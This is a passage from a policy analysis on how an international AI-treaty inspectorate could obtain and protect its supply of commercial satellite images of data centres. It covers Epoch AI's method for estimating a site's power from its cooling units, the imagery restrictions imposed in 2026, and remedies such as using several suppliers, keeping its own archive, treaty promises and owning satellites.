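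The privileges are more useful for images that the inspectorate already has. If a government later persuaded the operator to demand that the inspectorate destroy all its copies, officials couldn't lawfully search the inspectorate's archives to enforce the demand. The operator might still have a valid claim for breach of contract. The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle contract disputes, and UN contracts usually send them to arbitration. An inspectorate could also take a supplier to arbitration for failing to deliver, but the supplier would cite the clause that excuses it when a government intervenes.

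### Could a treaty create a right?

Some existing agreements come closer to giving an inspectorate a claim against governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member promises to cooperate with the OPCW and assist its staff. If a member ordered its satellite companies not to sell to the OPCW during an investigation, the OPCW could argue that the order broke this promise. The member would reply that a general duty to cooperate doesn't override its national security, and the convention doesn't mention satellite images. The Security Council could impose a clearer duty on all states, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

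An AI agreement could include a specific promise by its members not to obstruct sales of images to the inspectorate. For American companies, the promise might take effect partly through their existing licences, because section 960.8(a) requires every licensed operator to comply with the international obligations of the United States. It would restrain the US government, but it wouldn't require a company to sell. If the agreement also required members to ensure that their operators supplied the inspectorate, Commerce could argue that an operator that refused had breached its licence. The operator could reply that the obligation belonged to the government until Congress or a regulator gave companies clear instructions. The drafters would therefore do better to require each member to change its own licensing rules.

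## Which restrictions would blind an AI inspectorate, and which would only slow it?

A large data centre takes well over a year to build, so an inspectorate could follow its construction with pictures that arrive two weeks late. It would lose more if a rule blurred the pictures, because analysts estimate a site's power by counting its cooling fans. If pictures were withheld indefinitely, as they were in 2026, the inspectorate would lose both detail and timeliness. The area affected in 2026 seems to have included some of the largest AI sites outside the United States and China.

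### What do images show of a data centre?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and cladding, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Free Sentinel-2 images can show cleared land and a new hall. To identify the equipment around the hall, an analyst needs images with a ground sample distance of 50 cm or finer.

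The equipment matters because a finished hall looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together give such a site away:

- cooling units outside the building or on its roof, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top
- backup generators, in rows along the walls
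- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid

These features vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, the substation is often in its own building.

Images can also test what a company says about its progress. On 21 April 2025, the Emirati builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. The eastern end of the hall still had no steel in late August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the company had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

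Satellite images don't show the chips inside a finished hall or what they are computing, and they may not show whose chips they are, since AI companies often rent computing under secret agreements. Images are better at tracking construction than operation, because little changes outside once a site is running. Cars in the car park show only that staff have come to work. But a picture taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold, and nobody can take that picture later.

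### How does Epoch AI estimate a site's power?

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. The size of the cooling equipment therefore gives a rough measure of how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI works in four steps:

1. It finds a site through company announcements, news, permits or other databases. If it knows only the county, it searches Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images for cleared land and familiar building designs.
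2. It gets detailed images, mostly through the reseller SkyWatch, from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. Analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans.
3. It estimates the capacity of one unit from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit covers. The formula comes from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. It converts the total cooling capacity into the power of the computers.

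For $n$ units that can each remove $c$ megawatts of heat, the computers' power is

$$P = \frac{n \times c}{h}$$

where $h$ is slightly more than 1, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies $P$ by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch's model gives about 30 MW of cooling for each tower and 210.5 MW for all seven. According to the building's permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons a minute as 4.396 kW of cooling, which gives a total of 211.7 MW. The estimate from the image was within 1 per cent of that.

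The building's cooling capacity should lie between the power its computers draw and the power the whole building draws. With Epoch's factor of 1.2, the computers could therefore draw about 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the power of the computers across the whole site at 237 MW in September 2026, and their computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI sites.

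Omaha is one of the model's best results. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch knew the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch had some other figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. These checks probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors.

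A factor of 1.4 leaves much room for dispute. Suppose states agreed to cap each site at 100 MW of computing power, and the inspectorate estimated one site at 120 MW. The true figure could be 86 MW, which is within the cap. The inspectorate could be fairly confident of a violation only if its estimate reached about 140 MW, and even then it would be wrong about one time in ten if errors in both directions were equally common.

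Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much bigger errors. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch's model doesn't cover them, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

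Other documents help to catch such errors. Epoch had six sources on power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. American local governments publish many of the permits that Epoch relies on. In a country that doesn't publish them, an inspectorate would have fewer documents to check against and would rely more on the images.

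Estimating the number of chips from the power adds more guesswork. If the computers at a site draw 100 MW and each chip needs 1 kW, Epoch multiplies the 1 kW by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 57,000 chips. If the power estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4, the range is 41,000 to 80,000. The image doesn't show which chip is inside, so Epoch usually infers it from what the owner is thought to have bought recently. An inspectorate could do the same for Google or Microsoft, but a state hiding a data centre would presumably hide its chip purchases too.

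### What do proposals for AI agreements expect of satellites?

Researchers who have studied how to verify AI agreements mostly want to use satellites to find sites for inspectors to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite pictures as a highly feasible way to detect the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants, and estimates that the method could be ready in less than a year. But it warns that the pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may not always distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings.

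It gives thermal images the same high rating. Chips run day and night, so a data centre in use may stay within a narrow range of temperatures while the buildings around it warm and cool. There is less evidence that commercial satellites can detect this. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images to determine whether a site is running, but it gets them from drones, and the IAEA found the thermal images sold commercially in 2022 too coarse to be very useful. An inspectorate might not be able to fly a drone over a site without the state's consent.

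The paper also lists both kinds of image under national intelligence operations. It seems to assume that states would watch each other, as they did with missiles during the Cold War. Limits on commercial sales would matter less in that case, but they would still matter to an independent inspectorate that buys its images.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that satellite and aerial images will help find hidden data centres, "especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites". It also proposes using suppliers' records, cameras inside known data centres, and inspections during construction to check for hidden rooms. Some sites might escape most of these methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide computing on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or pictures would reveal it.

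An inspectorate would therefore use images mainly to find sites, follow their construction and estimate their power. A restriction can make one of these tasks impossible while barely affecting another.

### How much does a 14-day delay cost?

If the inspectorate orders a picture of a site every week and the operator holds each one back for 14 days, a picture taken on day 0 arrives on day 14 and the next arrives on day 21. Just before the second picture arrives, the inspectorate's newest picture is 21 days old.

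How much this matters depends on how fast builders work. At a site in Abu Dhabi, they began clearing land on 9 June 2025. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to be running by 1 December 2026, 540 days later. That is at the fast end of the range of estimates. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months for most data centres, counting from the first plans, and Epoch AI has estimated two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant.

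| | Greatest age of the newest picture | Share of a 540-day build | Share of a 30-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pictures, no delay | 7 days | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Weekly pictures, 14-day delay | 21 days | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Planet's withholding in 2026, on 5 July | 119 days | 22% | 13% |

Nobody could build a data centre unseen in three weeks. If cloud spoiled one of the weekly pictures, the newest usable one would be up to 28 days old, which is about 5 per cent of the shorter build and still tolerable. But researchers usually get detailed pictures less often than weekly. Epoch AI describes them as sporadic, while coarse ones are available about every three days in good weather. The inspectorate would therefore have to order its detailed pictures specially.

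The 119-day withholding in 2026 is more serious, particularly near the end of construction. Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. If the withholding had begun the day the roof was finished, the inspectorate would next have seen the site about a month before it began operating, with most of the equipment probably in place. The inspectorate could still have counted the fans, but it would have lost most of the time it had to raise the matter with the state or send inspectors before the site was running.

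Once a site is running, even a three-week delay in receiving images is long enough to train a large model. Epoch projects that the first two Abu Dhabi buildings will have the computing capacity of 253,000 H100 chips. Assuming they run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could perform about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 21 days and $2 \times 10^{27}$ in 119. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Even with the 21-day delay, the site could use 36 times that much computation to train a model before the inspectorate received a picture of the finished building.

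An agreement that limited training runs would therefore need something faster than satellite images, such as meters or inspectors inside the building. If an agreement limited the size of sites instead, a 14-day delay would only slow inspections.

### What would the other restrictions do?

A limit of 2 m, like the old one for Israel, would leave large halls easy to see. SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, could see damage to the roof of an Amazon data centre in the UAE in 3 m images. But the limit would prevent a reliable count of fans. One of the 5.5 m fans in Omaha would be less than three pixels wide at 2 m, compared with 18 at 0.3 m. Many sites instead use air-cooled chillers, which have much smaller fans (24 per chiller in Abilene). The Federation of American Scientists considers such fans distinct only in images finer than 30 cm.

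The inspectorate would then have to estimate power from the size of larger objects, which sometimes works. In Memphis, the local utility had said that one Colossus substation would supply 150 MW, so an analyst could guess that another of about the same size would supply a similar amount. That guess proved roughly right, but without the utility's figure the analyst could have inferred much less from the substation's size. If every supplier's imagery were limited to 2 m, the inspectorate could therefore follow construction but could not check a cap on power with any confidence.

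An indefinite regional withholding removes all detailed images of the region for as long as it lasts, unless other suppliers fill the gap. Sentinel-2 would still show that someone had cleared land and put up a large building. That might be enough to follow the construction of a declared data centre, but to tell an undeclared one from a warehouse, the inspectorate would usually need to see the generators and cooling units.

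The effect of an exclusive purchase depends on what the government buys. Planet Labs announced in *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) that it would give Germany exclusive use of dedicated satellite tasking. Such a contract reserves a satellite's time, but other customers can still buy pictures of the same place from another company. At worst, an inspectorate would wait longer for its orders. If a government managed to buy all the detailed images of one site, the effect there would be the same as if the images had been withheld, but the rest of the region would stay visible.

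If an operator refused to sell to the inspectorate alone, the inspectorate could still use what other buyers published. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. A refusal would do limited harm at the sites in that database, although the inspectorate could no longer choose the date of a picture. However, Epoch finds most sites through announcements, news reports and databases, and acknowledges that it will miss obscure ones, which an inspectorate would most need to look at itself. If every suitable operator refused it, the inspectorate would be nearly as blind at obscure sites as in a regional withholding, and journalists and researchers, who could still buy images, would not notice that anything was missing.

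The table assumes that all suppliers of detailed images apply the restriction, except in the first row, where it makes little difference.

| Restriction | Finding an undeclared site | Following construction | Estimating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day delay | Up to two weeks later | Up to two weeks later | Up to two weeks later |
| 2 m limit | Possible, with more false alarms | Little harm | Very rough |
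| Indefinite regional withholding | Only large clearings and halls | Rough, from free images | Impossible until it ends |
| Exclusive purchase of one site's images | The same, at that site | The same, at that site | Impossible at that site |
| Refusal of the inspectorate | Depends on free images and other buyers | Rough, unless other buyers publish | Only where other buyers publish |

### Did the restrictions of 2026 cover AI sites in the Gulf?

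Planet's March restrictions very probably covered the UAE's Ajman data centre and Stargate UAE, because its notice named the Gulf states as a whole. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) describes Stargate UAE as a 1 GW project within a still larger campus. Planet did not publish exact boundaries, and SatNews wrote of hundreds of separate boxes across Iran and the Persian Gulf, so a particular site could in theory have fallen between them.

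Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones had also struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later published detailed satellite pictures of two damaged Amazon sites in Bahrain. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, the damage was also visible in Sentinel-2 images that Bloomberg had checked. Data Center Map, a commercial directory, now shows the address and coordinates on its *Stargate UAE* page only to paying subscribers, because of the situation in the region.

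A government could thus have justified withholding pictures of these data centres on the same grounds as pictures of military bases.

It is less clear whether researchers who track AI sites lost any images. When Epoch AI updated its page on Stargate UAE on 23 November 2026, it had one detailed image of the site, taken 372 days earlier, on 16 November 2025. That gap is more than two-thirds of the expected construction time. The restrictions can't explain all of it, because it began more than three months before the war. Epoch gives no reason for the gap and may not have bought another picture. It mostly uses images from Vantor and Airbus, not Planet.

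Vantor's limits and Apollo Mapping's "no-go" zones could both have affected Epoch. Apollo Mapping had provided Airbus images for Epoch's database in 2025. Neither Vantor nor Apollo Mapping has said publicly whether its restrictions covered Abu Dhabi.

Whatever the cause, an inspectorate without a recent picture has to forecast, as Epoch did on its Abu Dhabi page. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. Ajman was due in December 2026, so Epoch concluded that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi were on track for the same month. The forecast is sensible, but the Ajman project had itself slipped by more than a year. An inspectorate that had to report whether the site was running would need more than a forecast from a year-old picture.

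### Who hosts the computing, and who licenses the satellites?

The United States and China dominate both. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15 per cent. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, and the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Epoch's current database can't provide a fair update, because most of its sites are American and its entry thresholds differ for other countries. Today's exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the order probably hasn't changed.

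Counting small fans requires optical images with a resolution of about 0.3 m, which come mainly from companies in the United States, China, France, Israel and South Korea. If the 2025 estimate is roughly right, two of these five states host about 90% of the computing that an inspectorate would watch.

The US government would have a conflict of interest if the inspectorate suspected an American company of exceeding a cap, because it could restrict the American satellite images that might prove the violation. China's government would have the same conflict over a Chinese site.

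Each state has much less control over pictures that the other's companies take. Outsiders can already study Chinese data centres. The Federation of American Scientists has published an Airbus picture of an Alibaba site in Zhangjiakou, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre. A restriction by the host state alone would therefore more often slow an inspectorate than blind it, provided the inspectorate could use images from the rival state's companies and persuade its own members to believe them.

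The Gulf states host large sites but license few good satellites, so they have to ask others to withhold images. Some are looking for partners. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes a defence agreement that Saudi Arabia signed with Turkey and Pakistan in August 2026. Turkey's Göktürk-1 satellite has a resolution of 0.7 m, which is too coarse to count small fans but would show a hall and its larger equipment. Such partnerships may give a host more images of its own, but they don't let it stop an American or French company from selling to an inspectorate.

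### Would a government use wartime controls against a treaty body?

A defender of the present system could reply that these controls are for wars, and that nobody would use them against an inspectorate in peacetime. The record partly supports this. The United States bought up the images of Afghanistan and asked for the withholding in 2026 while its troops were under threat. In ordinary times, it has let American companies sell very detailed pictures of its own AI sites. Epoch labels the cooling units, generators and substations in such pictures and publishes the results, and there is no sign that the government has tried to stop it. People would also wonder why if detailed images of one data centre disappeared from the market.

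But an inspectorate would have to work during wars too. In 2026, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi was in a war zone, whatever agreement its host had signed, and withholding images of a whole region affects everyone who needs them. Abdel-Ghani cites a New York Times warning that the restrictions hindered monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme and assessments of refugees' needs. Planet offered case-by-case exceptions, but no treaty obliged it to grant any.

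Some controls apply in peacetime as well as in war. The limit on images of Israel has been in force since the 1990s, and German sellers check every request for high-grade data. Before 2026, a government that wanted similar rules for data centres would have had to argue from a hypothetical attack. It can now cite the attacks on Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain.

The reply is therefore fairly convincing about a formal order to stop photographing an American data centre, which would be conspicuous and hard to justify in peacetime. It is much less convincing about a general limit on image detail, which would leave the halls visible but prevent the inspectorate from counting the fans. A government could present a rule that blurred all large data centres as a reasonable precaution against saboteurs, and could apply it to every customer without singling out the inspectorate.

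## What could make an inspectorate's supply harder to cut?

A national rule requiring companies to blur large data centres would bind only the companies that the country licenses, so an inspectorate's simplest protection is to buy images from companies in several countries. It could also keep its own archive, reserve time on a company's satellites, use free public images or launch its own satellites. States could also agree not to obstruct the inspectorate's purchases, or agree that a refusal to sell would lead to an inspection. Each of these measures would leave some government controls in place.

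| Remedy | Main cost | What could still cut or weaken the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | More contracts and more training | A joint restriction by allied governments, or sanctions |
| Own archive | Regular images of every site, suspected or not | Any control, as far as new images are concerned |
| Dedicated satellite time | Probably many millions of dollars a year | Orders and requests from the state that licenses the satellite |
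| Free public images | Analysts' time | Coarse pixels, and delays for security reasons |
| A treaty promise | Concessions during the negotiations | Security exceptions, and requests that leave no record |
| Own satellites | Tens of millions of dollars each, plus replacements | States that supply parts, launches, ground stations or money |
| Refusal as a trigger | Inspections caused by false alarms | Every control on images, if the state also keeps inspectors out |

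### How much do extra suppliers help?

After Planet stopped releasing images of the Middle East, the investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that relying on a single supplier was "clearly fragile". Adding suppliers helps, but one event may stop several at once, so the number of suppliers can be a misleading guide to how secure the supply is.

Suppose an inspectorate has four suppliers, and each refuses a given order with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. All four refuse in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Now add a 10 per cent chance of an event that makes them all refuse together, such as a request from Washington that its allies also follow. If $j$ is the chance of a joint refusal, $r$ the chance that one supplier refuses for its own reasons, and $n$ the number of suppliers, the chance of getting no image is

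$$P = j + (1 - j) \times r^n$$

which comes to 10.7 per cent. The probabilities are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show which changes help most.

| Suppliers | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|
| Four, with no joint refusals | 0.8% |
| Four, with a 10% chance of a joint refusal | 10.7% |
| Eight, with a 10% chance of a joint refusal | 10.0% |
| Three exposed to the joint refusal, and one that is not | 3.7% |

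Doubling the number of suppliers from four to eight barely helps if the same event can stop them all. Replacing one of the original four with a company outside the group cuts the risk of getting nothing by about two-thirds. Even if that company refused half of all orders, the risk would be 6.2 per cent, still well below 10.7 per cent.

For an American data centre, the outside supplier would probably be Chinese, and for a Chinese one it could be American or French. A data centre in the Gulf has no obvious outside supplier.

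The inspectorate could also lose several suppliers at once for commercial reasons. An inspectorate that buys French, Israeli and South Korean images through one reseller would lose all three sources if the reseller closed its account. A direct contract with each operator would be safer, although the inspectorate would lose some volume discounts and have to train its analysts on each system. It should also place a few orders with each company in quiet times, since Ukraine's experience in 2025 suggests that setting up a new supplier takes weeks.

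### What does an archive of its own protect?

In April 2026, Planet seems to have withdrawn images that its customers could already see. An inspectorate could make sure it has its own copies by placing a standing order, under which the operator photographs each site on a fixed schedule and sends every picture straight to the inspectorate's servers.

The contract matters as much as the servers, and would need to give the inspectorate a permanent licence, let it keep its copies when the agreement ends, and bar the operator from recalling them. The seller of new images from a German satellite would also need a permit covering repeated orders, or each detailed image would arrive five days late.

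Weekly pictures of 100 sites would total 5,200 a year, about three times what the IAEA acquired in 2023. At $300 each they would cost about $1.6 million, though new images usually cost more than $300. Some of that money would be spent on sites where nothing happens. But with a fixed schedule, the operator and its government couldn't tell which site the inspectorate has begun to suspect.

An archive can't supply images that were never taken. If a government stopped new images of a site while the roof was still open, the inspectorate would have a record of the foundations and perhaps of the rows inside, but not of the cooling units that arrived later. Once the restriction ended, analysts could compare the last image before the gap with the first one after it. The archive would also help the inspectorate show other states when it lost access to new images.

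Undeclared sites are a bigger weakness, because the inspectorate can't place a standing order for images of a site it doesn't know about. It could subscribe to Planet's daily images of a whole region and save them all, which would at least give it coarse pictures of a site taken before anyone suspected it.

### Could it reserve part of a satellite fleet?

Germany has bought two arrangements of this kind from Planet. The first, announced in mid-2025 in Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded €240 Million Satellite Services Deal*, provides dedicated capacity on Pelican satellites over certain European regions. It includes direct downlink, in which the satellite sends its data straight to the customer's ground station. The second is the civil contract of September 2026, for exclusive use of dedicated tasking. Germany's mapping agency will distribute the images to other civil authorities from a platform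 on European cloud servers. Planet Labs says no other civil government has bought the service before.

Reserved time would solve the problem of crowding out, because an inspectorate with its own share of each pass would not have to wait while the Pentagon photographed a war zone. Another government would also find it harder to buy exclusive rights to a site, because Planet would already have sold some of the time over it to the inspectorate. Direct downlink would deliver pictures sooner after they were taken, leaving officials less time to intervene.

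These satellites probably operate under an American licence. In its July 2026 paper on German law, Planet Labs wrote that it might be interested "in future" in licensing and operating its satellites in Europe, which implies that it did not do so then. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has also set conditions for the Pelicans in a separate licence. If the Pelicans are in Tier 2 or 3, a limited-operations directive could therefore stop Planet from photographing an area for Germany, however the contract with Germany describes the capacity. Keeping the images on European servers protects only those that have already arrived.

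Planet is also moving some of its manufacturing to Germany. *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin*, a Planet Labs announcement from September 2026, describes a factory that could eventually build 60 Pelicans a year, each with a resolution of about 30 cm. The company was making satellites there by 2 December, according to Euronews' *Planet Labs expands Berlin satellite production for German defence and economy* (2026).

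Building a satellite in Berlin doesn't change who licenses it. If Planet later operated some Pelicans from Germany, the German checks on each sale would apply to them, and the American rules might still apply. An inspectorate using those satellites could then have two governments able to restrict its supply instead of one.

The price is high for a small organisation. The first German contract was worth about $282 million (de Selding, *German government signs multi-year, $282M contract with Planet labs*). An inspectorate that spent $5 million a year on images would take about 56 years to spend as much. But the contract also covers other data and analysis, and an inspectorate would need far less capacity than the German government.

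A cheaper step would be for the inspectorate to include one term of such a contract in an ordinary order, allowing the operator to stop deliveries only if the law requires it. An operator that complied with an informal government request would then be in breach. The government would have to issue a directive, if the operator's tier allowed one, or let the sale go ahead.

Operators would dislike this clause, and some would refuse it. Those that accepted might still break it, because the damages they owed the inspectorate would be tiny compared with the value of their contracts with the US government. But the inspectorate would at least learn that the operator had stopped supplying imagery voluntarily, which is more than buyers usually learned in 2026.

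### How far can free public images go?

Anyone can download images from the EU's Sentinel satellites, so the inspectorate would not need a purchase contract that an operator could cancel. It could copy the full image archive for a region. This would take only storage and analysts' time, and would not reveal which site it suspected. Sentinel-2 images would show large building work but not a facility's cooling units, and Sentinel-1 radar could track some of that work through cloud.

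When Europe's Copernicus programme uses more detailed images than its own Sentinel satellites provide, it gets them from other satellites. According to the European Space Agency, the programme's emergency mapping service relies on commercial satellites such as Pléiades, SPOT and WorldView. Pléiades and SPOT are French, and WorldView is an American fleet that Vantor operates. An inspectorate that obtained detailed images through Copernicus would therefore still be exposed to French and American controls.

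Free access to Sentinel data also has a security exception. EU rules from 2013 open the data to everyone but let the European Commission restrict them if their release would put the security of the EU or its member states at too much risk. The delay in releasing images of the Gulf of Oman in July 2026 showed that a request from outside the EU can be enough to hold images back.

The other large free source, the American Landsat programme, has coarser pixels still, at 30 m for most colours, and its future is uncertain. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take over the work. Researchers fear that a Landsat run by companies would face the same pressures as Planet.

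### Could states promise not to interfere?

Arms-control treaties contain a promise that looks similar. In the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, each side relied on its own "national technical means", a treaty term for spy satellites and other equipment for watching from a distance. Dorn (1987) notes in *Peacekeeping Satellites* that the treaties prohibited tampering with these means or trying to disguise activities from them.

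Copying that clause into an AI agreement would do little for an inspectorate that buys its images. The clause required each state to leave the other's satellites alone, so it would forbid China from blinding an American spy satellite but would still let the United States tell Planet to withhold a picture. The inspectorate needs each state to promise not to use such powers over its own companies, which states would probably be less willing to do.

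The SALT promise was also backed by deterrence, because both superpowers had satellites and either could retaliate if the other interfered. An inspectorate has no comparable way to retaliate.

France suggested a way to connect the two ideas in 1978, when it proposed an international satellite agency. In a memorandum to the United Nations, the French Government (1978) wrote that where a treaty already provided for national monitoring, the agency's own monitoring would belong to the same category. An AI agreement could likewise give the images that an inspectorate buys the same protection as national technical means. It would then have to spell out what counts as interference, including at least:

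- orders and licence conditions that stop a sale to the inspectorate or reduce the detail of its images
- exclusive purchases of images of a site that the agreement covers
- informal requests to operators, whether or not the operator agrees
- sanctions that block the inspectorate's payments

It is unclear whether any draft AI treaty already contains such a promise. If none does, writing one needn't be difficult. France wanted its agency to prepare standard clauses and offer them to states negotiating disarmament agreements. An AI inspectorate, or the states planning one, could do the same.

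States would insist on a wartime exception, and a general exception would have covered everything that happened in 2026. A narrower one might let them delay images by up to 14 days but not withhold or blur them. Some governments would find even that too strict, because images released after two weeks would still show fixed targets near a data centre.

A treaty promise would work best against formal controls, which leave documents behind. It would work least well when a government telephoned an operator and informally asked it not to sell, because the inspectorate might know only that its order had failed. France proposed arbitration for disputes between its agency and a state, but arbitrators need evidence, and a case could easily take longer than installing the cooling equipment. The promise would also bind only the states that joined, so an operator in another country could still refuse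 to sell.

### Why does no international agency own such satellites?

An inspectorate that owned its satellites would not depend on anyone to sell it images. France proposed such a body, the International Satellite Monitoring Agency, at a special session of the UN General Assembly in May 1978. At the time, only the United States and the Soviet Union could take usefully detailed satellite photographs of any place they chose.

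The agency would have grown in three stages:

1. It would run a centre to analyse images supplied by states that had satellites.
2. It would build its own ground stations, which would receive data directly from those states' satellites.
3. It would have satellites of its own.

France insisted on the analysis centre from the start, so that the agency would not have to accept another government's interpretation of the images. But until the third stage, the superpowers could still have decided which images it saw. Even with its own satellites, the agency would not have been fully independent. If one state accused another of breaking an agreement, the agency would have needed the accused state's consent before it investigated, though the Security Council could also act.

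The General Assembly voted in December 1978 to study the idea, by 121 votes to none with 18 abstentions, and both superpowers abstained. Experts from 13 countries then wrote the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). They found no rule of international law that would forbid the agency to monitor states from space. Dorn gives their cost estimates, in 1980 prices:

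| Stage | Cost to set up | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis centre | $8 million | $25–30 million, plus any images it had to buy |
| Ten ground stations | $60–80 million | About $2 million per station |
| Three satellites | About $1 billion | Not given separately |

American prices have roughly quadrupled since then, so the three satellites would cost about $4 billion in today's money. The experts pointed out that even the full agency would cost well under 1 per cent of what the world spent each year on arms.

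Besides objecting to the cost, the United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would struggle to agree on who controlled the data, that analysts often need secret information from other sources to interpret a picture, and that the parties to a treaty can verify it best themselves. The Soviet Union complained that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. When France asked for a report on practical arrangements in December 1982, the Soviet Union and its allies switched from abstaining to voting against. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9. The following year, the Secretary-General reported that the General Assembly would first have to decide on a process and a legal framework, but no government took that step.

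Some American objections were reasonable. An agency whose members had to approve each picture would have been slow, and analysts do make mistakes when they have no other evidence. But Stanfield Turner, who directed the CIA when France made its proposal, later said that the American position had been wrong and gave a simpler reason for it: "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather." The two states whose cooperation the agency needed most would have lost an advantage by helping it.

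Commercial satellites have since made the first stage possible without their cooperation. *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn 1986) suggested starting with a centre that analysed images bought from the new French SPOT satellite. The IAEA has done something close to this since 2002. *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (Hashimoto 1994) called for a revived agency that would use both civil and military satellites.

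### Could an inspectorate afford its own satellites now?

Satellites have become much cheaper. Payload's *Planet Scores €240M Defense and Intelligence Contract* mentions ten Pelican satellites that Planet was building under an agreement with the Japanese company SKY Perfect JSAT, reportedly worth about $230 million, or $23 million per satellite. The UN experts had expected to pay $300–400 million for one satellite, which is more than $1.2 billion in today's money. The comparison is rough, because the experts included development costs and had a different kind of satellite in mind.

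A government still has to pay far more for a large fleet of its own. European governments planned to spend €1 billion to begin designing and developing a shared high-resolution constellation, according to de Selding. An inspectorate watching a few hundred buildings could manage with two or three satellites, but it would also need controllers, ground stations and replacement satellites every few years.

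The inspectorate might not need a state to license its satellites. An international organisation can register its own spacecraft, as the European Space Agency does, if enough of its members have joined the relevant treaties. But the inspectorate would have to command the satellites itself, because American law would apply if a company like Planet had the final say over what they photographed.

States would still have influence over an inspectorate that owned its satellites. American export controls on parts could limit how the inspectorate used them. The country hosting the main ground station could cut the station's power or data link, so the inspectorate would want stations in several countries and an agreement with each host. A hostile state could also jam a satellite's signals or dazzle its camera with a laser. The SALT promise not to interfere with verification satellites would be useful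 almost as it stands, because the inspectorate would have satellites to protect.

These controls are slower or more conspicuous than a request to an operator. A government that shut down an international body's ground station would have to do it openly. Even one modest satellite could therefore be worth having as a reserve, while commercial operators supply most of the pictures.

A non-profit called Common Space is trying something similar for aid workers and journalists. According to Fast Forward's *Common Space*, it was founded in 2025 to build high-resolution satellites that civil society would own and operate independently of any government. MapScaping's *Common Space* explains that the founders want to fill the gap between free, coarse images and expensive commercial ones.

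In May 2026 Common Space still needed to raise the money for a satellite, find a country outside American control to operate from, and work out how to keep its images from people who would misuse them. That country will have to authorise it, and may reserve powers like those of France or Canada. Bill Greer, its co-founder, wants to avoid financial dependence on any government, so Common Space might hesitate to rely on an inspectorate that governments fund. If it succeeds, it would be most useful to an inspectorate as an additional supplier whose largest customers don't include a defence ministry.

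### What if a refusal led to an inspection?

States could also agree that if the inspectorate can't get a usable image of a site for a set period, it gains the right to send inspectors there. A government would then benefit less from persuading satellite operators to withhold images of a data centre, because inspectors could visit it instead.

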